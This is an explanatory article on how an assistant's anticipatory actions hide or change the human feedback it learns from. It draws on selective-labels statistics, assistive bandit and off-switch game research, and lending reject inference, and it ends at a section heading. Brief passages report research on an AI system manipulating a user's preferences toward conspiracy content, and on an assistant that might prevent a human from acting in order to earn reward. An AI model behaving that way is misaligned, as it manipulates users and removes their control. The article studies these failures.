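# How an agent's anticipatory actions censor the feedback it learns preferences from

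## How acting early hides what a person wants

Some software assistants now take *anticipatory actions*, meaning they act on a prediction of what a person wants before the person has asked or chosen. For example, a calendar program declines a meeting for its user, or an agent that controls a desktop completes a half-finished form. Such an agent improves its predictions using *feedback*, which is any human reaction it can learn from: a request, choice, acceptance, rejection, correction, undo or approval. But the agent's decisions determine which of these reactions occur, so its record of what people want has gaps, and what the agent already believed determines where they are.

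The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's decision as a choice among four modes: staying silent, asking a question, offering assistance that the person can turn down, and acting on the outside world. Under its definition, a system is proactive only if it chose the moment or the goal itself and could have stayed silent. An alarm that the user set yesterday doesn't qualify, because the user fixed its trigger in advance.

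An agent can lose feedback in two ways. In *pre-emption*, the agent acts first, so nobody sees the choice the person would have made. For example, a waiter sets down a regular guest's usual coffee before the guest has looked at the menu. If the guest drinks it, the waiter doesn't learn whether they would have ordered tea. In *withholding*, the agent stays silent or refuses, so nobody sees how the person would have reacted to its help. The waiter does this when he judges that the guest wants no dessert and never brings the dessert menu. Pre-emption usually leaves some trace, since the guest can send the coffee back, but withholding seldom does. Tang and colleagues make the same point about software, where a system can observe the rejection of a poor suggestion but cannot observe, after staying silent, whether the person needed help.

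Researchers in other fields studied this gap long before it arose in assistants. Data have *selective labels* when they record an outcome only for the cases that an earlier decision let through, a problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised for machine learning in 2017. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out, so its records don't distinguish refused applicants who would have repaid from those who would have defaulted. Likewise, an untested patient has no confirmed diagnosis, a gap that medical researchers have long studied as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

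### Why the reason for a gap matters

Whether anyone can repair such a record depends on why the entries are missing. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin sorted the reasons into three kinds. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates them with a school survey of age, gender and obesity in which some pupils do not give their weight.

- If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the weights are *missing completely at random*. The gaps have nothing to do with the pupils, and the remaining answers are a smaller but fair sample.
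- If teenagers of a certain age refuse out of rebellion, the weights are *missing at random given what is recorded*. Among pupils of the same age, those who answered do not differ systematically from those who refused.
- If obese pupils keep quiet out of embarrassment, the weights are *missing not at random*. Their absence depends on the missing value itself, even after one allows for everything on record.

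The bias from pupils who refuse to answer out of rebellion can largely be corrected, because the school's files record each pupil's age. Suppose 100 younger pupils all answer and 10 are obese, while only 50 of 100 older pupils answer and 10 of those are obese. The raw answers give an obesity rate of 20 in 150, or 13%. Calculating the rate separately for each age group gives 10% for the younger pupils and 20% for the older ones, which averages to 15% overall. That estimate is sound if the other 50 stayed silent out of rebellion. If they were embarrassed about their weight, the estimate is too low, and the questionnaires can't show by how much.

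When an agent's choice to act depends only on features it logs, the user responses it prevents are missing at random. Suppose a calendar assistant decides which invitations to decline based on the organiser and the hour of the meeting, perhaps with some randomness, and logs both features. Among invitations with the same organiser and hour, the user is then about as likely to want the ones it declined as the ones it left to them. Now suppose the assistant has also read a chat message in which the user complained about the project, and the message isn't logged. The user is now less likely to want the declined invitations than the others with the same organiser and hour, so an analyst who treats the two groups as alike will overestimate how many of the declined invitations the user wanted. The responses are now missing not at random, because the assistant's choice depended on unlogged information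 related to what the user wants.

Human decision-makers constantly act on information that never reaches the model. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions the physician who looks at a fresh test result and the social worker who remembers a phone call. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of values compatible with the data. Developers of an agent are better placed than the school, since they can store whatever the agent's rule used. This is easy for a rule with three inputs but much harder for an agent built on a language model that reads the whole screen, because any detail missing from the log may have swayed the decision.

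Complete logging is still not sufficient, because analysts also need *overlap*, which means that every action they want to evaluate had some chance of being taken in every relevant situation. The decision rule that was running when the data were collected is the *logging policy*, and the probability that it chose a given action in a given situation is that action's *propensity*. An assistant that always declines meetings before nine has a propensity of one for declining them and zero for leaving them to the user. Its log records the reason for every gap but contains no information about what the user would have done with an early meeting. Mohan and Pearl state the general requirement that some cases of every combination must be observed, since otherwise the missing ones could be anything.

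*Counterfactual evaluation* estimates what would have happened under decisions that nobody took. *Off-policy learning* learns or evaluates one decision rule from data collected under another, often by weighting logged cases according to their propensities. Both techniques require overlap, so neither can evaluate an action that the logging policy never took.

### An estimate that freezes

A small example shows how such a gap preserves a mistake. A calendar assistant estimates the share of invitations its user wants to attend. If the estimate is under 50%, it declines each invitation; otherwise it leaves the choice to the user. The true share is 60%, so the assistant should always leave the choice to the user. It starts by watching the user make five choices and uses the share accepted as its estimate.

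Five observations are few. The chance that the user happens to accept two or fewer of them is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32.

So in about 32% of cases the estimate is 40% or lower, and the assistant then declines every invitation. The user makes no more choices for it to observe, so the estimate never changes. In the other 68% of cases, a later run of refusals by the user can still pull the average below the threshold. If the assistant keeps applying its rule to the running average, the overall chance that the estimate eventually gets stuck this way is about 53%.

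Another user wants only 40% of invitations but happens to accept three of the first five, so the assistant overestimates this user's interest. It leaves the choices to the user and therefore keeps observing them. The observed acceptance rate drifts down towards 40% and is certain to fall below 50% eventually, which takes ten more invitations on average. Chance produces underestimates and overestimates equally often, but the assistant corrects only the overestimates.

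Organisation theorists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even when the learner only samples less after a bad result, rather than stopping. In one example, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of one. The learner samples twice, then ten more times if the first average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. This happens because ten more draws shrink a lucky first average of +1 to about +0.17 in expectation, while one more draw shrinks an unlucky −1 only to −0.67. An assistant that asks less often about things it believes are unwanted has the same problem in a milder form, and the problem fades as observations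 accumulate.

More careful statistics help only partly. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who know the population they are drawing from and give small samples little weight. Their beliefs are unbiased on average, but when values are normally distributed, more than half of the learners still end up with beliefs below the population mean, offset by a minority with beliefs well above it. A company that pooled the estimates of all its users' assistants could therefore miss this pattern.

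Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result for a choice among several options. Their main condition is that a better record so far never makes an option less likely to be tried again. In their smallest case, a procedure tries two options once each and gives the third trial to whichever did better, with ties going to the first. If both options succeed 60% of the time, the first option's observed success rate is about 53% on average, by their formula.

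That proof covers only a given option at a given time. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when the results look good, or picking the option that looks best, pushes averages upward, so the net bias can be positive or negative. A firm that ends a trial of its assistant after a good week and reports the most popular feature may well publish a figure that is too high.

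Whether overestimates or underestimates last also depends on which belief stops the feedback. If the calendar assistant had accepted invitations automatically above 50% and left the rest to the user, the overestimates would have persisted and the user's choices would have corrected the underestimates. Denrell's theorem covers both directions. Errors last when they favour the action that ends observation, so an assistant that declines too much will tend to keep doing so, as will one that accepts too much.

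Retraining on the collected data does not help, and ordinary accuracy figures can hide the problem. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated an approval system whose initial training data contained no successful cases from a group making up 15% of the population. The system approved nobody from that group in any later round. Its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.811 on the data it had collected but 0.660 on an unbiased sample. A system with representative initial data scored 0.795 and 0.756, so it looked worse than the first system on collected data even though it performed better on the unbiased sample.

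One remedy is *exploration*, which means taking an action partly to learn from it, even when another action has a better expected outcome now. Suppose the frozen assistant left a random tenth of invitations to the user. Starting from two acceptances in five, it would need to observe five more choices on average for its estimate to return to 50%. That would take about 50 invitations, and the assistant would decline about 27 that the user wanted. A *hold-out*, which applies the same idea to evaluation, is a randomly chosen set of cases in which the system does not act, so that evaluators can see what happens without it. *Imputation* fills in a missing outcome with an estimate. It doesn't interrupt the user, but it can't correct the assistant's estimate here. If the assistant enters its own 40% for every invitation it declined, the estimate stays at 40% but appears to rest on hundreds of observations.

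### What an undo leaves in the log

The example assumed that a declined invitation produces no reaction, but real products usually give the user some way to undo an agent's actions. Microsoft's assistant Copilot can accept and decline meetings in Outlook, and Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* explains where users can review its recent actions. Copilot follows rules that users write, such as declining whatever conflicts with an existing meeting, so it has no learned estimate that could stop updating. An agent that does learn could treat each undo as a correction, but people do not undo everything they dislike.

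The share of an agent's actions that users undo depends on both how many actions are unwanted and how often users undo the unwanted ones, and logging more actions does not separate the two rates. Suppose 30% of an agent's actions are unwanted and users undo one in five of those. Out of 1,000 actions, 300 are unwanted and users undo 60, or 6% of the total. The result would also be 6% if 10% of the actions were unwanted and users undid 60% of those, or if only 6% were unwanted and users undid them all.

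This is a general problem in learning from positive and unlabelled data, where some cases are marked as confirmed positives and the rest may be positive or negative. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) calculates the share of positives that are marked by dividing the share of all cases that are marked by the share that are positive, here 6% / 30% = 20%. Anyone who knows one of the two unknown rates can work out the other. Without further assumptions, the data can't determine either rate because, as the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains, a case may be unmarked because positives are rare or because few positives are marked.

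The strongest assumption in that survey is that positive and negative cases never look alike, so every action resembling an undone one would count as unwanted. This assumption fails for calendars, because the same Thursday meeting can be welcome in March and a nuisance in April. Undos are also probably not a random sample of the unwanted actions. A user will probably restore a declined meeting with their manager within minutes and never notice a declined webinar. If so, undos overrepresent visible, serious mistakes relative to small ones, and the data are missing not at random.

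The developer can settle this with information from outside the log. If the developer asks users about 100 randomly chosen actions and they call 30 unwanted, an undo rate of 6% means that users undo only one in five unwanted actions. An agent that instead treats the other 94% as approved will grow more confident and act more often, leaving even fewer choices to the user. Similarly, Tang and colleagues warn that a high acceptance rate may only mean that the system picked easy users or set persuasive defaults.

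### Hidden and changed preferences

Acting early can change a preference as well as hide it. Suppose an assistant declines a weekly seminar for three months, then asks whether the user would like to go, and the user says no. The user may never have cared for the seminar, in which case the assistant was right to decline. Or perhaps the user would have enjoyed it in the first month but has since fallen behind and lost touch with the people there. In that case, declining first hid the preference and then changed it, and the assistant learns only what the user wants now, even if the answer is honest.

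Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between hidden and changed outcomes in decisions about people generally. Under selective labels, an outcome goes unobserved. Under what they call intervention effects, the decision changes the outcome, as when enrolling in a treatment programme improves a patient's health. An assistant can still uncover a hidden preference by asking a question or pausing at the right time. If the assistant has changed the preference, the best available evidence comes from a hold-out group of other users whom it left alone from the start. That evidence shows what similar users would have wanted on average, which may differ from what this user would have wanted.

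*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model to show why later satisfaction is poor evidence of what a person originally wanted. In the model, an AI system's actions can change the standard by which a person judges those actions. For example, Bob in his natural state does not want to see conspiracy theories, but once he has been exposed to them, he wants more. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to expose him every time. Most of the feedback it collects will be sincere praise, even though the best policy by the standards of Bob's natural state was never to expose him.

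Bob had a clear preference to begin with, but in *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that many people do not. After a choice, people tend to value the option they took more and the rejected option less, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Their answers also shift with how a question is framed and whether it asks them to choose, rate or price the options. An agent that pre-empts a choice may thus remove the occasion on which a preference would have formed, and asking afterwards is not a neutral way to measure any preference the person already had.

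This is a fair objection to the idea that an assistant only has to uncover an existing wish, but the calendar example does not depend on that idea. Its 60% can mean the share of invitations the user would have accepted if the assistant had left the choice open. That share is well defined whether the user already knew what they wanted or decided on the spot.

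## A robot that must choose between acting and watching

The calendar assistant's user could judge each invitation as it arrived. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a harder case, in which the person is still finding out what they like. In its example, a robot helps someone organise a desk. The person tries one layout after another and learns from use which ones work, while the robot sees only which layouts the person picks.

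The model builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial named after slot machines. A player faces several arms, each with its own unknown average payout, and has a limited number of pulls to find the best arm and profit from it. The player's *regret* is the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. In the assistive version, a human and a robot play together for the human's reward. Only the human sees what each pull pays, so the robot can learn about the payouts only from the human's choices.

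Chan and colleagues compare three ways for a human and a robot to share the arm pulls. In the standard variant, the human requests an arm in every round and the robot then pulls that arm or a different one, so it sees what the human wanted even when it overrules them. In the turn-taking variant, the two alternate pulls. In the preemptive variant, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one. If the robot pulls, it doesn't get to observe a human choice in that round.

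### Explore, observe, exploit

Each game in the experiments had four arms and lasted 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 with a fixed probability, drawn anew for each game, and 0 otherwise. The experiments simulated the human with several strategies. The "greedy" strategy picked a random arm one time in ten and otherwise the arm with the best record so far. Win-stay-lose-shift repeated an arm that had just paid and otherwise switched to a different one at random. Three more strategies used sophisticated learning rules. For comparison, another simulated human knew the arms' probabilities from the start and picked the best arm except for occasional random slips.

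The robot was a neural network trained over many simulated games with one of these strategies as its partner. Training used the payouts, but during a game the network received only its own last action and the human's choices.

In the preemptive variant, robots that had practised with a learner settled into three phases. The robot first pulled all the arms evenly, which gave the human a good idea of how much reward each one gave. Then it let the human pull and watched which arm they chose. For the remaining rounds, it pulled the arm it estimated to be best.

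In the first phase, the robot explores on the human's behalf. It can't see the payouts, so it learns nothing directly from those pulls, but they make the human's later choices informative. In the last phase, the robot collects no feedback, so it can't correct a mistaken choice of arm. That risk is reasonable when the payouts never change and the game ends after 50 rounds.

When the researchers trained the robot on the assumption that the human already knew the payouts, the exploring phase disappeared, because someone who knows the arms doesn't need them demonstrated. This robot treats a beginner's experiments as settled preferences. Averaged over 100,000 games, almost every learning strategy did worse with its help than without it. A preemptive robot with the correct assumption reduced regret for three strategies, including the greedy one and win-stay-lose-shift.

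The same false assumption also did harm in the standard variant, where the robot sees every request. It reduced the greedy human's reward by about 4 units over 50 rounds, whereas a robot with the correct model increased it by about 2.

In the standard variant, the robot and human can get stuck in a way similar to the frozen calendar estimate. Suppose one arm has a known payout and the other an unknown one. The human always requests whichever looks better, and the robot pulls whichever arm the human has requested most often. If the unknown arm pays badly at first, the human requests the known one, the robot pulls it, and neither tries the unknown arm again. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens often enough to keep the average loss per round above zero, however long the game lasts. Seeing every request doesn't help the robot, because the human has stopped learning too.

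A human can signal more easily in the standard variant than in the preemptive one. Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, but in the standard variant the robot can infer from each request whether the last pull gave a reward. With a robot's help, the strategy's regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Much of that advantage depends on requests not counting as pulls. In the preemptive variant, every choice the robot sees is also a pull that counts, so the human can't choose a poor arm just to signal.

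### How much the choices must reveal

Chan and colleagues also derive a minimum for the information a successful robot needs. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot's chance of pulling an inferior arm in some round is at most *f*. Their Proposition 6 states that the human's choices up to that round must then carry at least

(1 − *f*) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. One bit is the amount that settles a question with two equally likely answers, so finding the best of four arms takes two bits. If the robot is to err at most 10% of the time with four arms, the bound requires 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits. With sixteen arms it requires 2.6. These figures are low because the proof rounds one term up to a full bit. Without the rounding, the requirement for four arms would be about 1.4 bits.

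A robot that can't see the rewards can be reliably right only if the human's behaviour has given it enough information. The proposition concerns the standard variant, but its argument also applies to the preemptive one, where the rounds the robot takes for itself provide no information. More computing power can't replace the missing choices. The human must also have something to convey, which is why the robot's early demonstrations help. In the preemptive experiments, the human was easier to help when its strategy was less random, which is consistent with the bound.

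Watching for longer brings diminishing returns, because people's choices reveal less as their habits settle. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) proves limits on how well an observer can estimate the value of options from another player's choices. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) gives a form of this result in which the lower limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the player tried the option, so halving the limit takes four times as many tries. Efficient learners try an inferior option ever more rarely, and their total tries of it grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so four times as many tries could mean going from 100 rounds to 100 million.

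Petriconi and colleagues estimate the learner's current opinion of each option, which is easier than estimating the option's true value. Their method still has to rely on rounds in which the learner might plausibly have chosen differently. Once someone orders the same lunch every day, an assistant can be confident about their favourite but has little evidence about their second choice, which it will need to know when the favourite sells out.

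### What one look is worth

A smaller game shows when a robot should give up a round to watch. There are two options, the person prefers the same one throughout, and the robot is 70% sure which. A right action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The robot can let the person choose only in the first round, which subtracts 0.6 for the effort.

If the robot always acts on its guess, it earns 0.7 per round on average, or 0.7*n* over *n* rounds. If it watches once and the person always chooses rightly, the first round yields 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and every later round yields 1. The total is

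0.4 + (*n* − 1) = *n* − 0.6.

This exceeds 0.7*n* when 0.3*n* is more than 0.6, so watching breaks even at two rounds and pays from three on.

Now suppose the person chooses rightly only 80% of the time. The first round yields 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The robot must then decide whether to trust a choice that contradicts its guess. Such a choice is right with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the chance that it is right is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. The robot should follow it. Since it should also follow a choice that confirms its guess, it copies the person in either case and is right 80% of the time from then on. The total is

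0.2 + 0.8 × (*n* − 1) = 0.8*n* − 0.6,

which exceeds 0.7*n* only when *n* is more than six.

| Rounds | Always act | Watch once, person always right | Watch once, person right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

In general, watching once is worthwhile when the number of rounds exceeds the loss from watching divided by the gap between the person's accuracy and the robot's confidence. If the person is right 70% of the time or less, watching once is never worthwhile, because no single choice would change what the robot does. If the robot may watch a second time after a choice that contradicts its guess, and the person's mistakes are independent, watching becomes worthwhile at six rounds instead of seven.

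The calculation depends on the robot's confidence being accurate. Suppose the robot is 95% sure of its guesses, but only 70% of them are right. Over ten rounds with a person who always chooses correctly, it expects 9.5 from acting and 9.4 from watching first, after subtracting 0.6 for the effort of choosing. It therefore acts and earns 7 on average, 2.4 less than if it had watched first. Because it never watches, it also stays overconfident. The 0.6 covers only the effort of choosing, whereas a lender that explores on real applicants risks defaults.

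### When preferences shift

A single observation is enough only if the preference doesn't change. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent whose user's preferences sometimes change. They distinguish questions the agent asks before acting from corrections the user gives afterwards. They prove that if an agent never uses corrections, its number of errors is proportional to the number of rounds, even if the preference shifts only once. If the agent instead updates after its first error following each shift, its number of errors is proportional to the number of shifts.

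The proof of the first part uses two actions and a preference that shifts once, from the first to the second, at a random time. The agent is confident of the preference and asks nothing. Its observations are the same whenever the shift happens, so its actions can't depend on the timing. Its best strategy is to take the first action until halfway through the game and then switch to the second. On average, it errs in about a quarter of all rounds, or 25 in a game of 100. If it receives corrections, it errs once, learns the right action and makes no more errors.

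The second part of the theorem assumes that every error draws a correction and that the correction identifies the right action, but real users are less diligent. If each error has an independent one-in-five chance of being corrected, the agent makes five errors per shift on average, so the expected total is still proportional to the number of shifts. If users never correct some kind of error, the agent can keep making it indefinitely.

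The first part of the theorem assumes an agent that doesn't suspect a shift. An agent that knew the preference would change at some random time would, by the middle of the game, see about a 50% chance that it had already changed, and so would have good reason to ask. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out catching shifts by checking in advance. An agent that let a reliable user choose in every tenth round would make at most nine errors after a shift, but it would interrupt the user ten times in every hundred rounds.

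Liang and colleagues found that agents which rely on questions tend to stop asking. They used language models to simulate 40 users of a household robot and reversed the users' preferences partway through. An agent that could ask beforehand but not learn from corrections had confidently recorded the old preferences, so it no longer noticed any ambiguity. After a chance to adapt, it succeeded on 35.7% of tasks, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory and 68.3% for one that learned only from corrections. In a simulated shop, the agent that only asked in advance reached 56.0%, which was better than the 27.0% with no memory but still below the 66.9% with corrections alone.

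Shifting preferences are easier to handle when the person always moves first. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the preference change as often as every round, provided the changes don't depend on how the game goes. They give efficient learning methods for both sides whose average reward eventually reaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. But in every round of their game the human acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an assistant that can act before the human does.

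### Waiting for permission

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the choice between acting and waiting to a single round. A robot can carry out a planned action, shut itself down, or wait while a human decides whether to allow the action. The action's value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative, and the robot is unsure which. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, write the robot's incentive to wait as

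E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The first term is the expected result of waiting, and the second is the expected result of acting at once or doing nothing, whichever is better.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 70% and −1 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.4 on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly yields 0.7, so the incentive to wait is 0.3. With a human who is right 80% of the time, waiting yields 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the incentive falls to 0.1. It disappears when the human is right 70% of the time, the same point at which looking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. This game has no penalty for waiting. With a penalty of 0.6, the robot would act at once even with a perfect human, since there are no later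 rounds in which to use what it learned.

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In their example, an assistant has a program that would delete some files for the human. The program is of type A or type B, and the human's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with all six combinations equally likely. Only the assistant knows the program's type. Running the program has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

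| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant to always wait, and for the human to allow the program on version 2.0 and stop it otherwise. The average payoff is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

If the human can now see the full version number and the assistant always waits, the human would allow the program on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6. They can do better if the assistant runs type A at once and waits only with type B. When asked, the human then knows that the program is type B and can safely allow it on 1.1 and 2.0 and stop it on 1.0. Type A contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 and type B contributes 3 + 3 = 6, for an average of 8/6, or 4/3. Waiting is a useful signal here because the human knows the version number, but it works as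 a signal only if the assistant sometimes doesn't wait.

The plan is the best available for the pair, but it removes feedback because the assistant never sees a decision about a type A program, including the harmful one on version 1.1. This does no harm in a single round with known values, but over repeated rounds a misjudged value could go uncorrected. Garber and colleagues assume one round, free human feedback and a perfectly rational human, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

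### Simulated people and real ones

Chan and colleagues say their work is limited mainly by its simple simulated humans and by an environment with no state that changes from round to round. On a real desk, moving a lamp changes the value of the next move. Training the robot also required a known model of how the human learns. In the standard variant, the researchers tested robots trained with the wrong model. A robot trained with the greedy learner helped simulated humans with any of the four imperfect learning strategies, but one trained with a near-optimal learner made five of the six simulated humans worse off. They published no such tests for the preemptive variant, where the robot would have fewer observations to help it detect the error.

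Even when a robot has a correct model of a human's bias, its assistance may help little. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a human who avoids risky arms even when they give higher rewards, in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*. They gave the robot an exact description of this bias, and the robot could also see which category of reward each pull produced. In games where the risky arm was better, the human alone earned 82.0 on average, the human with the robot 84.1 and an unbiased player 100.4. The gain from assistance was not statistically significant. In games where the safe arm was better, the human and robot together earned slightly less than the biased human alone.

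A wrong model can also make a robot impossible to correct even while it watches the human act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which shape they want. At one point, the human can place a block at the side or on top. Only the side works for the first shape, but both moves work equally well for the second. A side block is therefore twice as likely if the human wants the first shape, and a robot that gave this shape a probability *b* should raise it to 2*b* / (1 + *b*). If the human wants the first shape and the robot starts by giving it a 30% probability, a side block raises that to only 46%, and the robot still builds the second shape. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, neither move lets the human get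 the first.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose moves partly to be understood. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot can infer from a block on the side that the person wants the first shape. This works well when people do signal deliberately, as the simulated people in the experiments did.

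*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant with real people, who built houses in the video game Minecraft while the assistant tried to help without seeing the plan. Models that assumed people maximise their reward predicted their behaviour badly. One such simulated builder finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. Models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players came much closer to human behaviour, and the researchers used one of them to train their final assistant. People needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. This is encouraging evidence that an assistant trained with simulated people can help real ones. But the experiment doesn't test the choice between acting and watching, because the person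 and the assistant build at the same time and the assistant can keep watching while it acts.

In the same study, training could lead to both ways of losing feedback. An early assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its attempts to place or break a block were wrong. To make it more active, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own actions instead of for its joint progress with the human. They warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant may earn more reward by preventing the human from acting and taking the actions itself.

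## Lending, where a refused applicant never shows whether they would have repaid

Many lenders decide on loans with a *scorecard*, a statistical model that estimates the chance of default from the details of an application. They fit the scorecard to past loans, so it reflects only people whom an earlier scorecard or a loan officer accepted. Refusing an applicant is a form of withholding, and it leaves the lender with no data on whether that person would have repaid when it fits the next scorecard.

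*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that accepted applicants can differ greatly from applicants in general, using data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those it had selected in the usual way. Monedo normally accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, so if the random sample represents all applicants, between 73% and 84% of those it refused would have defaulted. Its selection was far better than chance, but roughly one in five of those it refused would have repaid.

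A lender that tests its scorecard on past borrowers will also overrate it, because those borrowers had scored well on an earlier one. In a simulation where the researchers knew every applicant's outcome, this kind of test predicted that 1.4% of the applicants the scorecard would accept would default. The actual rate among new applicants was 21%.

### How a refusal becomes permanent

Retraining adds outcomes only for the kinds of applicant the lender already accepts. A group can drop out because the first data set contains none of its successful borrowers, as in the simulation by Chien and colleagues. They also describe three other causes.

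Faulty records can lead a lender to keep refusing people who would probably repay. Suppose 100 people with the same details borrow and 70 repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of the repayments as defaults. The lender sees only 42 repayments. If it requires an estimated repayment rate of 50%, it refuses everyone with those details from then on, so it gets no new loan data to correct the estimate. A temporary policy can have the same effect. A lender that tightens its rules for one round may exclude a whole group, and later models then lack the data needed to readmit it. A change to the application can also cause mistaken refusals. If applicants no longer have to state whether they own a home, homeowners who leave the answer blank may look riskier than they are.

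The simulations covered eight versions of the lending problem, each with 12 rounds of retraining. When the initial data contained no successful borrowers from the group, the system approved 0% to 2.7% of the group's applications. With representative initial data, it approved 33.5% to 65.5%.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

*Reject inference* is the credit industry's term for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. In the simplest form, a lender scores them with its existing model and labels those above a chosen risk level as defaulters and the rest as repayers. In a variant called parcelling, the lender groups refused applicants by score and assigns each group a default rate, usually higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores.

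Neither method adds information about the people refused. Suppose a lender accepts 100 of 200 applicants with identical recorded details, and 10 of those accepted default. If the lender assumes that the other 100 would have defaulted at the same rate, its estimated default rate for all 200 is 10%. If it assumes they are twice as risky, the estimate rises to 15%, and the extra five points come entirely from the assumption. The first assumption fails if, for example, staff turned people down over court judgments that the data don't include.

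*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, of which 169 ended in default. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 60.8%, if none would have. Reject inference was applied to these data in 2013, and the paper concludes that the data do not identify the quantity the method is supposed to correct. Scarone and Baeza-Yates, cited in the paper, found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of relevant cases it finds, collapses.

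Some guesses are still useful for prediction. Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards on Monedo's accepted borrowers, handling the refused applicants in various ways, and tested the scorecards on the randomly approved loans. The last column below gives the default rate among the applicants each scorecard would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
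|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a score cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Label a selected few, in stages | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The researchers' staged method first sets aside the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because a model's predictions for them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants with the most extreme scores, marking more of them as defaulters than as repayers. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until performance stops improving. Labelling every refused applicant would make the sample more representative, but errors in the labels would outweigh the benefit.

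Kozodoi and colleagues gained more by correcting the tests than by correcting the training data. They assigned each refused applicant a random outcome, using the default probability from an earlier scorecard, and measured the new scorecard's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results, which reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. For an average loan of $375, with half the money lost in a default, they estimated that better testing added $29.27 in profit per loan, compared with $2.97 from better training. However, they needed the randomly approved loans to confirm that the guesses were good, so a lender with outcomes only for its usual borrowers couldn't have checked them.

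### Heckman's correction for hidden reasons

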